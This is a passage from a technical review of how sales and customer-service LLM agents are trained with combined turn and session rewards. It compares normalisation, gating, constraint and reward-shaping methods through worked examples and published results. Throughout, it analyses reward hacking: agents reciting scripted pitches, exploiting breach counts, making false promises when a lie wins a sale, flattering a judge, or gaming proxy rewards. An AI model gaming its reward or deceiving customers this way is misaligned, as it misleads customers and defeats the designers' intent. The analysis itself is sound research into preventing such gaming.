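*IB-RL* offers clearer evidence of a cost in the other direction. It measured how often the agent's claims conflicted with the customer's registration details. For the larger model, this rate was 2.5 per cent after fine-tuning and between 8.5 and 13.5 per cent after reinforcement learning. Across both model sizes, the rate rose in six of the seven versions trained by reinforcement learning. This looks like rule neglect if accuracy was part of the turn score; otherwise, the agents were breaking a requirement that the reward left out.

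In the same study, when the researchers removed the measures that stabilise training, the sales agent began to recite repetitive templates after about 25 rounds. This resembles reward hacking but is not, because the agent's reward fell at the same time.

Studies of service agents rarely separate turn rewards from session rewards. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025) describes an agent whose rewards include a penalty of up to 1 point for length and another for invented information. Measures of service and safety both improved during training, so the length penalty did not stop the agent from getting better at its job, but its separate effect is unknown because the agent was trained on all the rewards together. *Adapting Technical-Service LLM Agents with Latent Logic Augmentation, Robust Noise Reduction* (2026) compares ways of scoring an answer and tests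 the differences for significance, but it does not compare turn rewards with session rewards.

Live trials have the same limitation. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports an eight-day controlled experiment with a support agent for referral programmes. The trial compared complete systems, including the knowledge base and tools, so it does not show whether the reward caused the result. The offline test stopped after the agent's first response, so it could not measure a long-term goal.

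*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports the largest field experiment on selling. It tested Javo, a sales agent made by Tannenbaum's own company, on 100 websites with 14.8 million visitors. The company fine-tuned the agent on commercial conversations, then trained it to prefer replies that had preceded progress towards a sale over replies that had preceded a stall or an exit. This training gave feedback on single turns based on what happened next in real conversations, and used no per-turn rules. Among visitors who used the chat, conversion was 21.6 per cent higher with Javo than with a general-purpose model in the same interface (95 per cent confidence interval 16.9 to 26.3).

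That interval extends almost 5 percentage points on either side of the estimate. Meituan's separate normalisation raised conversion by a relative 1.3 per cent, an effect that even a trial of this size would probably not have detected.

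## Ways of combining turn and session rewards

Separate normalisation is one of several ways to keep either turn rewards or session rewards from dominating when the two are combined. Four simulated calls to the same restaurant owner make the methods easier to compare. In call A, the agent recites a polished pitch in replies of the ideal length. In call B, it gives short, natural answers. In call C, the only one that ends in a sale, it explains the contract at length. In call D, it rambles.

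The table shows each call's advantage under two procedures. The first adds the two rewards and then normalises the total, with a sale worth 1, 20 or 100 points. The second normalises each reward separately and then adds the results.

| Call | Turn reward | Sale | Added, sale worth 1 | Added, sale worth 20 | Added, sale worth 100 | Normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: recites a pitch | 9 | No | +1.18 | −0.37 | −0.54 | +0.69 |
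| B: answers briefly | 8 | No | +0.51 | −0.49 | −0.56 | +0.06 |
| C: explains the contract | 6 | Yes | −0.17 | +1.70 | +1.73 | +1.10 |
| D: rambles | 5 | No | −1.52 | −0.85 | −0.63 | −1.84 |

If a sale is worth 1 point, crowding out begins, because training makes the replies in C, the only call that made a sale, less likely. If a sale is worth 100 points, C gets a large advantage but the other three calls' advantages are almost equal, so the agent learns little from the rules and may neglect them. Separate normalisation ranks C first and still distinguishes sharply between A and D. But it also gives a positive advantage to A, a scripted pitch that failed, so it does not protect against rule hacking.

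### Normalising each reward separately

DuCA, the Meituan method, uses its two value functions to give every reply two advantages. It normalises each set across the batch, then combines them:

$$A_{\text{total}} = w_{\text{turn}}\hat{A}_{\text{turn}} + w_{\text{session}}\hat{A}_{\text{session}}.$$

Yang and colleagues set both weights to 1. In the table above, the average of the four calls stands in for the two value functions.

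Enlarging the whole session reward has no effect on this total. If every session reward is $k$ times as large, the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ are also $k$ times as large, and $k$ cancels:

$$\frac{kR - k\mu}{k\sigma} = \frac{R - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026), a paper on agents that use software tools, gives the values for a reward of 1 or 0. With a success rate of $p$, a success gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a failure gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. At a conversion rate of 22 per cent, these are +1.88 and −0.53, whether a sale is worth 1 point or 1,000. The change in scale would also cancel in DuCA, once its value function had learned the new scale.

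A manager who thinks the agent is neglecting sales therefore cannot correct this by scaling up the whole session reward. Raising only the value of a sale has an effect, because Meituan's session reward also includes a deduction for violations. If violation scores vary between calls with a standard deviation of 10 points and a sale is worth 1, sales account for less than 1 per cent of the variance in the session reward. Separate normalisation would then balance the turn rules against a session reward that mostly measures violations.

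The balance between rules and sales depends on the two weights and on how much each reward happens to vary. In terms of turn points, a sale is effectively worth

$$\frac{w_{\text{session}}}{w_{\text{turn}}} \times \frac{\sigma_{\text{turn}}}{\sigma_{\text{sale}}},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{sale}}$ is the standard deviation of a reward of 1 for a sale and 0 otherwise. The next table uses equal weights and assumes that the advantages vary as much as the rewards themselves.

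| Conversion rate | Standard deviation of turn rewards per call | Effective value of a sale, in turn points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 13.8 |
| 22% | 3 | 7.2 |
| 50% | 3 | 6.0 |
| 22% | 1 | 2.4 |

None of these values reflects what a sale earns the company. In the earlier example, the three long explanations were worthwhile only if a sale was worth more than 52 points. With equal weights, separate normalisation values the sale at about 7 points, so it discourages the explanations. The session weight would have to be about seven times the turn weight to encourage them. Separate normalisation prevents a reward from dominating because its numbers are large, but crowding out can still occur if the weights undervalue a sale.

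The effective value of a sale also drifts during training. As the agent masters the length rule, its scores vary less from call to call, and normalisation magnifies the differences that remain. When the spread of turn rewards falls from 3 to 1, a sale loses two-thirds of its effective value (last row of the table), although by then the agent has little left to learn from the rule.

Call length can also shift the balance. If a program counts every turn as a separate sample, long calls contribute more to the mean and standard deviation. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* shows that the advantage of a success is then multiplied by $\sqrt{\Delta}$ and that of a failure is divided by it, where $\Delta$ is the average length of failed conversations divided by that of successful ones. If failed calls last 12 turns and successful ones 8, a sale gets 22 per cent more credit and a failure 18 per cent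 less blame.

The conflicting discount settings in the Meituan paper matter less. Under the main text's settings, later turn rewards count for less in the advantage of an earlier reply, while under the appendix's settings they all count in full, which adds noise. At the start of a ten-turn call, a reply's own length score has about 28 per cent more influence under the main text's settings, assuming that each turn is one step, the value function is accurate and turn rewards vary independently. The spread of the length score, which is unpublished, could easily make a bigger difference.

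*GDPO* uses no value function. It normalises each reward within a group, adds the results, and rescales the sum across the batch. Rescaling keeps the updates from growing as designers add rewards. Suppose two answers can each earn two rewards of 1, and one answer earns neither. GRPO gives the other answer an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both, while GDPO gives it 0.71 for one and 1.41 for both.

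This does not help when every call in a group fails, because the sale reward then contributes nothing. *ToolVerse* (2026), another paper on tool-using agents, makes the same point. If call C had also failed, GDPO would rank the four calls by turn reward alone, and C would get −0.63 for explaining the contract. DuCA is less prone to this problem because it uses a value function.

A simpler remedy, not dividing by the standard deviation, failed to teach a model the right format in one experiment. *GDPO* trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools, with one reward for the right call and another for the right format. Averaged over five runs, 76 per cent of its outputs had the right format under GRPO and 81 per cent under GDPO. Under GRPO without the division, none did, although the model learned to choose tools about as well. The format reward ran from 0 to 1 and the correctness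 reward from −3 to 3, so this looks much like rule neglect.

### Progress now and progress later

*MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) normalises immediate and delayed effects separately in an emotional-support chatbot. An LLM judge rates on three dimensions how far the user is from having their emotional needs met, and combines the ratings into a single distance. The reward for a reply is the reduction in that distance. Its *return* is this reward plus all later ones, discounted by a factor of 0.95 per turn.

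The program compares the returns of replies at the same turn number in different conversations, because returns vary systematically with the turn. It compares immediate rewards across all turns in the group. The final advantage is the average of the two normalised values. In the example below, the user's distance goes from 10 to 9, 9.5 and 6 in one conversation, and from 10 to 8, 7.5 and 7.5 in another.

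| Reply | Immediate reward | Return | Normalised return | Normalised reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation 1, turn 1 | 1.0 | 3.68 | +1.00 | −0.06 | +0.47 |
| Conversation 1, turn 2 | −0.5 | 2.83 | +1.00 | −1.19 | −0.09 |
| Conversation 1, turn 3 | 3.5 | 3.50 | +1.00 | +1.81 | +1.40 |
| Conversation 2, turn 1 | 2.0 | 2.48 | −1.00 | +0.69 | −0.16 |
| Conversation 2, turn 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | −1.00 | −0.44 | −0.72 |
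| Conversation 2, turn 3 | 0.0 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −0.81 | −0.91 |

The second reply in the first conversation might be a difficult question that upsets the user but leads to a breakthrough. It would get −1.19, the lowest value in the table, if only its immediate reward counted. Credit for the later progress raises this to almost zero.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method with four conversations per group and three random seeds. On a benchmark of long support conversations, a seven-billion-parameter model scored 15.7 before training, 28.2 after GRPO and 58.2 after MICA. Both methods used the same judge's rewards, but GRPO added them up and gave every reply in a conversation the same credit. The gap is good evidence that how credit is assigned to replies can matter as much as the reward itself.

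The evidence for mixing the two comparisons is less consistent. In one ablation, the seven-billion-parameter model passed 8.7 of 30 test cases with the mixture, 6.7 with returns alone and 6.0 with immediate rewards alone. A later experiment on the same model varied the weights given to the two comparisons and ran five trials for each setting. The model passed 9.0 cases with the mixture, 8.4 with returns alone and 8.0 with immediate rewards alone. The mixture came first both times, but its lead over returns alone was 2.0 cases in the first experiment and 0.6 in the second.

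MICA addresses the short-sightedness that can lead to crowding out, because a reply that sacrifices immediate progress can still earn credit. It does not test a conflict between a rule and a sale, since its immediate and delayed rewards both measure progress towards the same goal. Conversations also lengthened from about 27 turns to 32 as the weight on returns increased. Zhang and colleagues see the extra length as useful in emotional support, but it might not be useful in sales.

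### Gates

A *gate* makes one score depend on passing a separate check. In Meituan's turn reward, a turn that fails the check on repetition and scripts gets −2 in place of its length score. If the scores were added instead, a perfect length could make up for some of the penalty.

If two of the nine replies in call A fail the gate, the call's turn reward falls from 9 to 3. After separate normalisation, its advantage falls from +0.69 to −1.96. If the agent rewords those two replies just enough to pass, the advantage returns to +0.69.

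A gate therefore blocks only the forms of rule hacking that its checks detect. It also doesn't reward improvement beyond passing. If the repetition limit is 0.4, a reply that scores 0.39 earns as much as one that scores 0. Meituan's gate affects only the turn reward, so it doesn't forbid anything outright. A failed reply lowers the reward by at most 3 points, so a sale with an effective value of 7 points outweighs two failures.

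The gate also changes how much the length rule counts after normalisation. Suppose length scores average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and one reply in ten fails the gate. The penalties raise the standard deviation of single-reply rewards to 0.86, so a difference of 0.2 in length score counts as only 0.23 standard deviations. Once the agent stops failing the gate, the same difference counts as a full standard deviation, which makes the length rule more than four times as influential.

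Designers can also use the outcome as the gate. *GDPO* tests this with mathematics problems, rewarding a model for a correct answer and for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length limit was much easier to learn. Models reached an almost perfect length score within about 100 training steps, while their accuracy fell. They exceeded the limit about as often when the weight on length was reduced to 0.75 or 0.5, and clearly more often only when it was reduced to 0.25.

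The team then gave the length reward only for correct answers. The table shows results for a model with seven billion parameters on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
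| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the ordinary reward, both methods shortened answers but lowered accuracy, and GDPO recovered only part of the loss. Adding the gate to GDPO raised accuracy above its starting level while cutting most of the excess length. On this test, changing the reward helped more than changing only the normalisation. The gate suits this kind of crowding out because the model can no longer get the easy reward while failing at the harder task.

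A sales version would give turn points only in calls that end in a sale. Calls A, B and D would get no points, so the agent would no longer gain from a pitch that follows the rules but fails to sell. But about four calls in five fail, so the rules would have no effect on most of the training data, whereas the mathematics model answered about half its problems correctly from the start. This condition would also be wrong for a rule that matters in its own right, since an agent that refused to make a false promise and lost the customer would get no credit for its honesty.

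### Scaling a preference score within limits

Fliggy, Alibaba's travel platform, uses a chatbot to call hotel managers and persuade them to lower room prices. *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes its training method, Reward-Enhanced Policy Optimization (REPO). The main reward is a preference score from a model trained on human choices between replies. An LLM judge checks tone and procedure, and simple rules detect faults such as repeated phrases, leaked reasoning and internal company terms.

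The program adds the points from the judge and the rules, limits the sum $E$ to between −100 and 100, and uses it to scale the preference score $P$:

$$R = \begin{cases} P\,(1 + E/100) & \text{if } P > 0 \\ P\,(1 - E/100) & \text{if } P < 0 \end{cases}$$

The factor is always between 0 and 2, so marks from the judge and rules can cancel a preference score but never reverse its sign. Good marks enlarge a positive score or move a negative one closer to zero, and bad marks do the opposite. The preference scores in the table are invented, but the −30 is the deduction in Fliggy's published judge instructions for treating a hotel's silence as agreement to a price change.

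| Reply | Preference score | Points from judge and rules | Factor | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite offer | +1.2 | 0 | 1.0 | +1.2 |
| Persuasive, but treats silence as agreement | +2.0 | −30 | 0.7 | +1.4 |
| Blunt offer | −1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Blunt offer with every possible bonus | −1.0 | +100 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The last row shows the protection against rule hacking. A disliked reply cannot earn a reward above zero, however well it follows the rules. If the rewards were simply added, enough rule points would make its total positive.

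In the second row, the agent proposes to change a hotel's price without consent, yet receives a higher reward than it would for a polite offer with no faults. A single reply would need several serious violations to lose its whole preference score. The penalty also depends on how much people like the reply. The same violation removes 0.6 points when the preference score is 2 and only 0.03 when it is 0.1. Bounded scaling is therefore a poor way to enforce a requirement that the company would never give up for a better conversation.

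The limit on the sign also protects less than it seems to, because training compares each reward with the expected reward. If a conversation with an angry manager usually earns −1, a reward of 0 is better than expected and makes the reply more likely. Rule points could therefore still make a disliked reply more likely. The published judge instructions only allow scores of zero or below, so any bonus would have to come from the simple rules.

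Under those instructions, the judge first checks the agent's earlier replies and gives the new reply a score of 0 if it finds any fault in them. This avoids blaming a new reply for an old mistake, but it leaves another gap, because the judge no longer deducts points for violations after the first fault.

Three experts rated 30 conversations from Fliggy's service and tested the models on 45 difficult ones in which an earlier system had made mistakes. *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, defines the rating scale, on which 1 means unusable, 3 means minor issues and 5 means excellent. The untrained model averaged 3.43. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), one of the comparison methods, trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model.

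| Training | Average rating | Conversations with an excellent reply | Difficult cases fixed | Fixed with no remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3.80 | 33% | 93% | 40% |
| PPO | 3.33 | 10% | 87% | 33% |
| GRPO | 4.30 | 43% | 71% | 44% |
| REPO | 4.63 | 67% | 93% | 76% |

REPO produced excellent replies in 20 conversations and GRPO in 13, a gap slightly less than twice its standard error if we treat the samples as independent. REPO produced problem-free fixes in 34 cases and GRPO in 20, a gap more than three times its standard error. The experts' judgments are therefore reasonable evidence that REPO's replies were better.

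The results provide much less evidence for bounded scaling in particular. Zeng and colleagues attribute the gains to reward design because the reinforcement-learning methods used the same settings and training budget. But REPO changed both the sources of reward and the way of combining them. They did not compare it with a model that uses the same preference score, judge and rules but simply adds their points.

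REPO's reward also doesn't include the outcome of the call. REPO may still help with sales, because people who knew the job chose the preferred replies, and it beat an older system in a live trial. It limits how far rules can distort a preference score, but it cannot correct a preference model that scores pleasant replies above successful ones.

### Weights that follow the gradient

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Multiple Goals*, varied the reward weights during training. Their method, MORE, trains sales and service agents at ByteDance. An agent has to use customer details correctly, such as a credit limit or an interest rate, and also sound natural. When the team added the rewards for these two aims together, both scores fell and training became less stable, with the standard deviation of reasoning accuracy across training rising from 0.030 to 0.073.

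In their solution, the model starts each training round by practising recovering customer details and calculating with them. A frozen copy of the model then serves as a reference while the agent learns to write better replies, and a penalty for drifting away from that copy discourages the agent from losing those skills. This separates the two conflicting aims without having to decide how much of one to trade for the other.

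Each reply receives several rewards, including ones for naturalness, faithfulness to the facts and coverage of the customer's needs. The program rescales each reward to between 0 and 1, then estimates its gradient, which shows how strongly that reward would change the model. With $n$ rewards, the one with the largest gradient gets a weight of 1, the next gets $1 - 1/n$, and so on down to $1/n$. The program then uses GRPO to train the model on the weighted sum.

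MORE's weighting increases dominance in the ordinary sense. Suppose three rewards have gradients of size 3, 2 and 1. With equal weights, the largest contributes three times as much as the smallest. MORE assigns weights of 1, 2/3 and 1/3, so the contributions become 3, 1.33 and 0.33, and the largest contributes nine times as much as the smallest. A method meant to restrain dominance would instead reduce the weight of the largest gradient.

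Some features limit how much the ranking favours rules with large gradients. It can multiply the ratio between two contributions by at most $n$, whereas weights proportional to gradient size would square that ratio. Rescaling the scores beforehand removes some differences caused only by units. The ranking can also change during training. Once an agent has mastered a rule, that rule's gradient should shrink and its weight should fall, while separate normalisation would keep magnifying the small differences that remain. Early in training, however, an easy rule may have the largest gradient and gain even more influence from the ranking.

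In the example of the four restaurant calls, the ranking of the two rewards determines which call gets the highest advantage. Rescaling the turn rewards to between 0 and 1 gives 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. If the turn reward has the larger gradient, it ranks first, and the weights are 1 for rules and 0.5 for a sale. Call A then has the highest advantage, +1.00, while C, the successful call, gets +0.33. If the sale reward ranks first, C gets +1.54 and A gets 0.

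The ablation on ByteDance's sales data removes one part of MORE at a time. An LLM judge gave the scores, and higher is better.

| Version | Naturalness | Reasoning | Faithfulness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MORE | 1.65 | 1.55 | 1.28 | 1.57 |
| Without adaptive weights | 0.97 | 1.44 | 1.18 | 1.48 |
| Reasoning and replies trained together | 1.22 | 1.39 | 1.14 | 1.56 |
| Without reasoning training | 1.43 | 1.27 | 1.20 | 1.53 |

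Removing adaptive weights caused the largest drop in naturalness and lowered every other score. Li and colleagues write that it also caused the largest drop in reasoning, but in their results reasoning fell by only 0.11 without adaptive weights, compared with 0.16 when they merged the two stages and 0.28 without reasoning training.

Naturalness received one of the higher average weights and improved greatly, which fits the idea that ranking favours whichever reward is already influential. No other score fell as a result, so the extra influence seems to have done no harm here. The team did not test the opposite ranking, which would show whether favouring the largest gradient is better than favouring the smallest.

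The judge used for this test also supplied the training rewards, so higher scores could partly reflect learning what the judge scores highly. A human evaluation of 241 replies per model reduces this concern, because MORE also came first on all five measures, including naturalness and faithfulness. But the comparison models were complete alternatives, so the human ratings do not isolate the effect of adaptive weights.

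MORE also did better than a scripted system in a live sales trial, but neither it nor REPO was trained with a reward for making a sale. MORE's ranking would handle such a reward badly. In a group of calls with no sale, the reward would have no gradient, so MORE would rank it last and give all the higher weights to the turn rules.

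## Rules as limits, and turn rewards derived from the outcome

Most of the methods above change how much a turn rule counts relative to the sale, but they still reward the agent for following it. A company can remove that reward by turning the rule into a limit, which penalizes the agent only when it breaks the rule too often. It can also derive turn rewards from the sale itself, so that a reply earns points for bringing the sale closer, whatever its length.

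### A limit instead of a reward

Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the average reward of a policy $\pi$ and $J_C(\pi)$ for its average cost, such as the share of replies that break a rule. A *constrained decision problem* asks for the policy with the highest reward among those whose cost stays within a limit $\delta$:

$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le \delta.$$

The usual way to solve it is to charge a price $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier, for cost above the limit:

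$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\, \max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - \delta\bigr).$$

(This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the ones in advantage estimation and in Wang and Huang's model.) Training improves the agent at the current $\lambda$, then raises $\lambda$ if $J_C$ is over the limit $\delta$ and lowers it, but never below zero, if $J_C$ is under. At the solution, $\lambda(J_C - \delta) = 0$, so either the agent is exactly at its limit or $\lambda$ is zero. An agent well inside the limit therefore gains nothing by following the rule more strictly.

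Suppose the restaurant sales agent may exceed 40 tokens in up to 40 per cent of its replies. If it gives three 60-token explanations in a typical ten-reply call, it exceeds 40 tokens in only 30 per cent of them and incurs no penalty. The explanations are worth giving if they raise the chance of a sale at all. Under the bell-shaped length score, they were worth giving only if a sale earned more than 52 points. The agent also loses its incentive to recite the 30-token pitch, because the pitch's length no longer earns points.

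The agent could still exploit the way the company counts breaches. A 41-token reply and a 300-token reply each count as one long reply, so the agent could deliver a monologue every time it is allowed a long reply. Limiting the average number of excess tokens would prevent this.

A limit of this kind also applies to an average over many conversations. If a company allows false promises in 1 per cent of calls, the highest-scoring agent makes them in the calls where a lie is most likely to win the sale. Limits therefore suit budgets and rules that are only a means to a sale. For a requirement that must never be broken, the company needs a check that blocks any offending reply before the customer sees it.

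### Limiting how often an agent gives vouchers

To control spending, Gao and colleagues set a limit on their food-delivery agent, which was supposed to issue vouchers in fewer than 30 per cent of conversations. A fixed penalty per voucher could achieve the same rate, but someone would have to guess its size. Suppose the gain in reward from a voucher varies evenly between zero and some maximum, and the agent issues one whenever the gain exceeds the penalty.

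| Largest gain from a voucher | Voucher rate with a fixed penalty of 0.7 | Penalty that gives a rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0.35 |
| 1.0 | 30% | 0.70 |
| 2.0 | 65% | 1.40 |

The right penalty depends on how much vouchers help, and this changes as the agent learns other ways to calm a customer. Gao and colleagues therefore adjust it after every batch of conversations. If $e_k$ is the voucher rate in batch $k$ minus the target, the next penalty is

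$$\lambda_{k+1} = \text{clip}\Bigl(\lambda_k + K_P\, e_k + K_I \sum e + K_D\, \Delta e_k,\; 0,\; \lambda_{\max}\Bigr).$$

Engineers call this a PID controller, after its proportional, integral and derivative terms, which respond respectively to the current excess, the total excess so far and the latest change in the excess. The constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set the strength of each response. The clip keeps the penalty between zero and a maximum, which was 5 in these experiments.

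As printed, the formula makes the agent offset early overspending. Suppose the voucher rate is 50, 45 and 38 per cent in the first three batches and exactly on the 30 per cent target in the fourth. With $K_P = 0.2$, $K_I = 0.07$ and no derivative term, the penalty reaches 0.15 after the third batch and still rises to 0.18 after the fourth, because the accumulated excess is 0.43. The penalty settles only once batches below the target have cancelled that excess.

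This may explain the shape of the published training curves. Voucher use fell over roughly the first 40 updates, then recovered and settled near 28 per cent. The penalty spiked once and stayed low afterwards, as the theory predicts for an agent inside its limit. In a second run with a target of 20 per cent, the agent reached the limit again after about 60 updates, and the penalty spiked a second time.

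The test results for the seven-billion-parameter model compare three ways of handling the cost:

| Training | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Conversations with a voucher |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2.60 | 38.8% |
| Fixed penalty | 2.52 | 24.6% |
| Full controller | 2.74 | 30.8% |

A simpler adjustment without the PID controller ended at 34.5 per cent. The full controller came closest to the target but finished slightly above it.

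The comparison with the fixed penalty shows that one constant was too high, but not whether a well-chosen constant would have done as well. Gao and colleagues do not state the size of that penalty, and a smaller one would have allowed more vouchers. It is also odd that satisfaction was higher than with no penalty, because a limit only removes options and cannot raise the highest total reward an agent could reach. The gap of 0.14 is under two standard errors by the estimate used earlier. If it is real, the penalty must have helped the agent learn, perhaps by making it practise other ways of resolving complaints.

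How well the agent kept to the limit also depended on the customers. On an easier set of test customers, the same agent issued vouchers in 34.6 per cent of conversations, a rise of 3.8 percentage points, which is as large as the effect of removing the PID controller. The easier customers were more often willing to accept any form of compensation, whereas most of the harder ones insisted on a refund. A larger model, with 14 billion parameters, stayed under 30 per cent on both sets. The penalty applies only during training, and the finished agent does not count its vouchers, so its spending can drift when the mix of customers changes. A company with a firm budget would also need to count vouchers in the live system.

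The agent has some room to avoid the penalty because of how training applies it. The program adds the customer's final satisfaction to the reward of every turn, but subtracts the penalty only from the turn that issues the voucher. In one published conversation, the agent offers a 5-unit voucher in one reply and issues it in the next. The offer receives the satisfaction reward but no penalty. The controller can compensate by raising the penalty on the issuing turn, but the replies that lead up to a voucher still carry none.

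The cost is also just the number of voucher actions. It doesn't include the value of a voucher or any other concession, so a promised refund uses none of the budget.

Gao and colleagues kept length and repetition in the turn reward and did not test any conversational rule as a limit. Using a rule as a limit would also have a drawback, because the rule provides no further signal once the agent is within the limit. Training then relies on sales, which most conversations never reach.

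### Turn rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a turn reward that can fill this gap without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every state $s$ of the conversation a score $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*. A reply that takes the conversation from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ earns an extra

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

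In a conversation with three replies, the extra rewards add up to

$$\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\bigr] + \gamma\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\bigr] + \gamma^2\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\bigr] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The terms for $s_1$ and $s_2$ cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. With $T$ replies, only $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$ remains. If the potential is zero once the conversation has ended, the sum is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which the agent cannot change because it does not control the starting state. Every policy's average total therefore shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of the policies stays the same.

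A natural potential for a sales agent is the estimated chance of a sale. The next table shows two calls to the same customer, with $\gamma = 1$ and a sale worth 1 point.

| Reply | Estimated chance, call with a sale | Turn reward | Estimated chance, call without a sale | Turn reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 → 0.35 | +0.15 | 0.20 → 0.40 | +0.20 |
| 2 | 0.35 → 0.30 | −0.05 | 0.40 → 0.55 | +0.15 |
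| 3 | 0.30 → 0.60 | +0.30 | 0.55 → 0.50 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 0.60 → 0 (call over) | −0.60 | 0.50 → 0 (call over) | −0.50 |
| Sum | | −0.20 | | −0.20 |

Adding the sale gives totals of 0.80 and −0.20, which differ by exactly the 1 point a sale is worth. Within each call, though, the agent learns which replies helped. The third reply in the successful call earns 0.30 immediately, and the last earns 0.40, which is the 1 point for the sale minus the 0.60 that the agent gives back.

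This holds even if the estimates are inaccurate. If flattery makes a model overestimate the chance of a sale by 0.3, the agent gains 0.3 for the flattery and loses it again by the end of the call. A poor estimate can slow learning or mislead an agent that trains only briefly, but it cannot make flattery worthwhile in the long run. The sale reward lacks this protection, because an agent that fools the judge at the end of the call keeps the point.

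A small change to the formula can break the guarantee. If a designer rewards progress but ignores setbacks, the agent could raise the customer's interest from 0.3 to 0.5, let it fall and raise it again, earning 0.2 each time. Ng, Harada and Russell cite a simulated cyclist that learned to ride in circles because it was rewarded for moving towards a goal and not penalised for moving away. If the designer instead leaves out the final deduction, the agent keeps its points for a warm conversation that ended without a sale.

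The benefit also depends on the training algorithm. If GRPO adds up each call's rewards and gives every reply the same advantage, the extra rewards add −0.20 to every call with this customer. Subtracting the group's average cancels this constant, so the agent learns nothing from the extra rewards. They help if a reply gets credit only for rewards from its own turn onwards. Its credit is then the final result minus the estimated chance of success just before that reply, which is 0.80 for the opening of the successful call and 0.40 for the last reply. PPO's value function already makes this comparison, so a PPO agent gains less from the extra rewards.

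The extra rewards do not change the ranking of policies, so they cannot impose a requirement that the sale reward lacks. Suppose a designer lowers the potential by 2 for each false promise. The agent loses 2 points when it makes the promise and regains them when the call ends and the potential returns to zero. If lying wins more sales, it remains the best policy. The designer could make the loss permanent, but it would then be an ordinary penalty, with the usual problem of choosing its size.

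Meituan's length score can change which policy is best, because the agent still has the points it earned for 30-token replies when the call ends. If brevity is only a means to a sale, the designer could drop the length score and reward changes in the estimated chance of a sale. A short reply would then earn points when it keeps the customer interested and lose them when it leaves out the price. A rule that matters in its own right needs a limit, a lasting penalty or a block.

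### Giving each reply its share of the result

Another group of methods uses what happened in complete conversations to work out which replies deserve credit. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) does this for an agent that searches for information and then answers a question. Its method, MT-GRPO, rewards the search, for example, when the results contain the correct answer. It normalises this reward and the reward for the final answer separately within a group, which gives two advantages. The search is credited with its own advantage plus a weighted version of the final answer's, while the answer is credited only with the final answer's advantage.

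A sales version might reward an opening question if the customer answers with the restaurant's monthly order count, which the agent needs for a quote. Suppose this happens in two of four calls, one of which ends in a sale, and the weight is 1.

| Call | Customer gives the number of orders | Sale | Advantage of the opening | Advantage of the last reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | +2.73 | +1.73 |
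| 2 | Yes | No | +0.42 | −0.58 |
| 3 | No | No | −1.58 | −0.58 |
| 4 | No | No | −1.58 | −0.58 |

In the second call, the opening gets credit for obtaining the number even though a later reply lost the sale. GRPO with the sale reward alone would give that opening −0.58. The turn reward also applies only to the turn that earned it, so a good opening cannot make a bad closing line more likely.

The customer's answer becomes the new proxy, and an agent could exploit it by refusing to quote a price until the customer gives the number. This would score well but irritate customers. If all four calls fail, the sale outcome doesn't distinguish between them, so the openings are ranked by the number alone. The method also suits search better than sales, because a program can check search results against a known answer. The third reply of a sales call has no known answer, and it may be a greeting in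 one call and a price in another.

*Feedback decomposition* divides a single score for a whole conversation among its turns. In *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback via Large Language Model Reward Decomposition*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) use a language model to read the conversation and assign the shares. A smaller reward model then learns to predict these shares, so that it can score new replies during training.

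If the shares in every conversation add up to the session score and there is no discounting, the total reward is the same as before, and so is the best policy. This holds even if the language model divides the credit badly. The guarantee no longer applies when the smaller model scores new replies, because its predictions need not add up to the actual session score.

Suppose "Shall I send you the contract?" appears mostly in calls that are about to succeed, and the reward model learns to give it 0.25 points as its predicted share of the result. An agent that asks this in all ten replies earns 2.5 points, more than the 1 point for a sale, while the customer loses patience. The new proxy rewards replies that resemble those in successful calls. The designer can fix the proxy by subtracting all the predicted shares at the end of the call and giving the reward for the real result instead. The shares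 then become changes in a potential, which is the sum of the shares so far, and the proof above applies.

### Planning what to say separately from wording it

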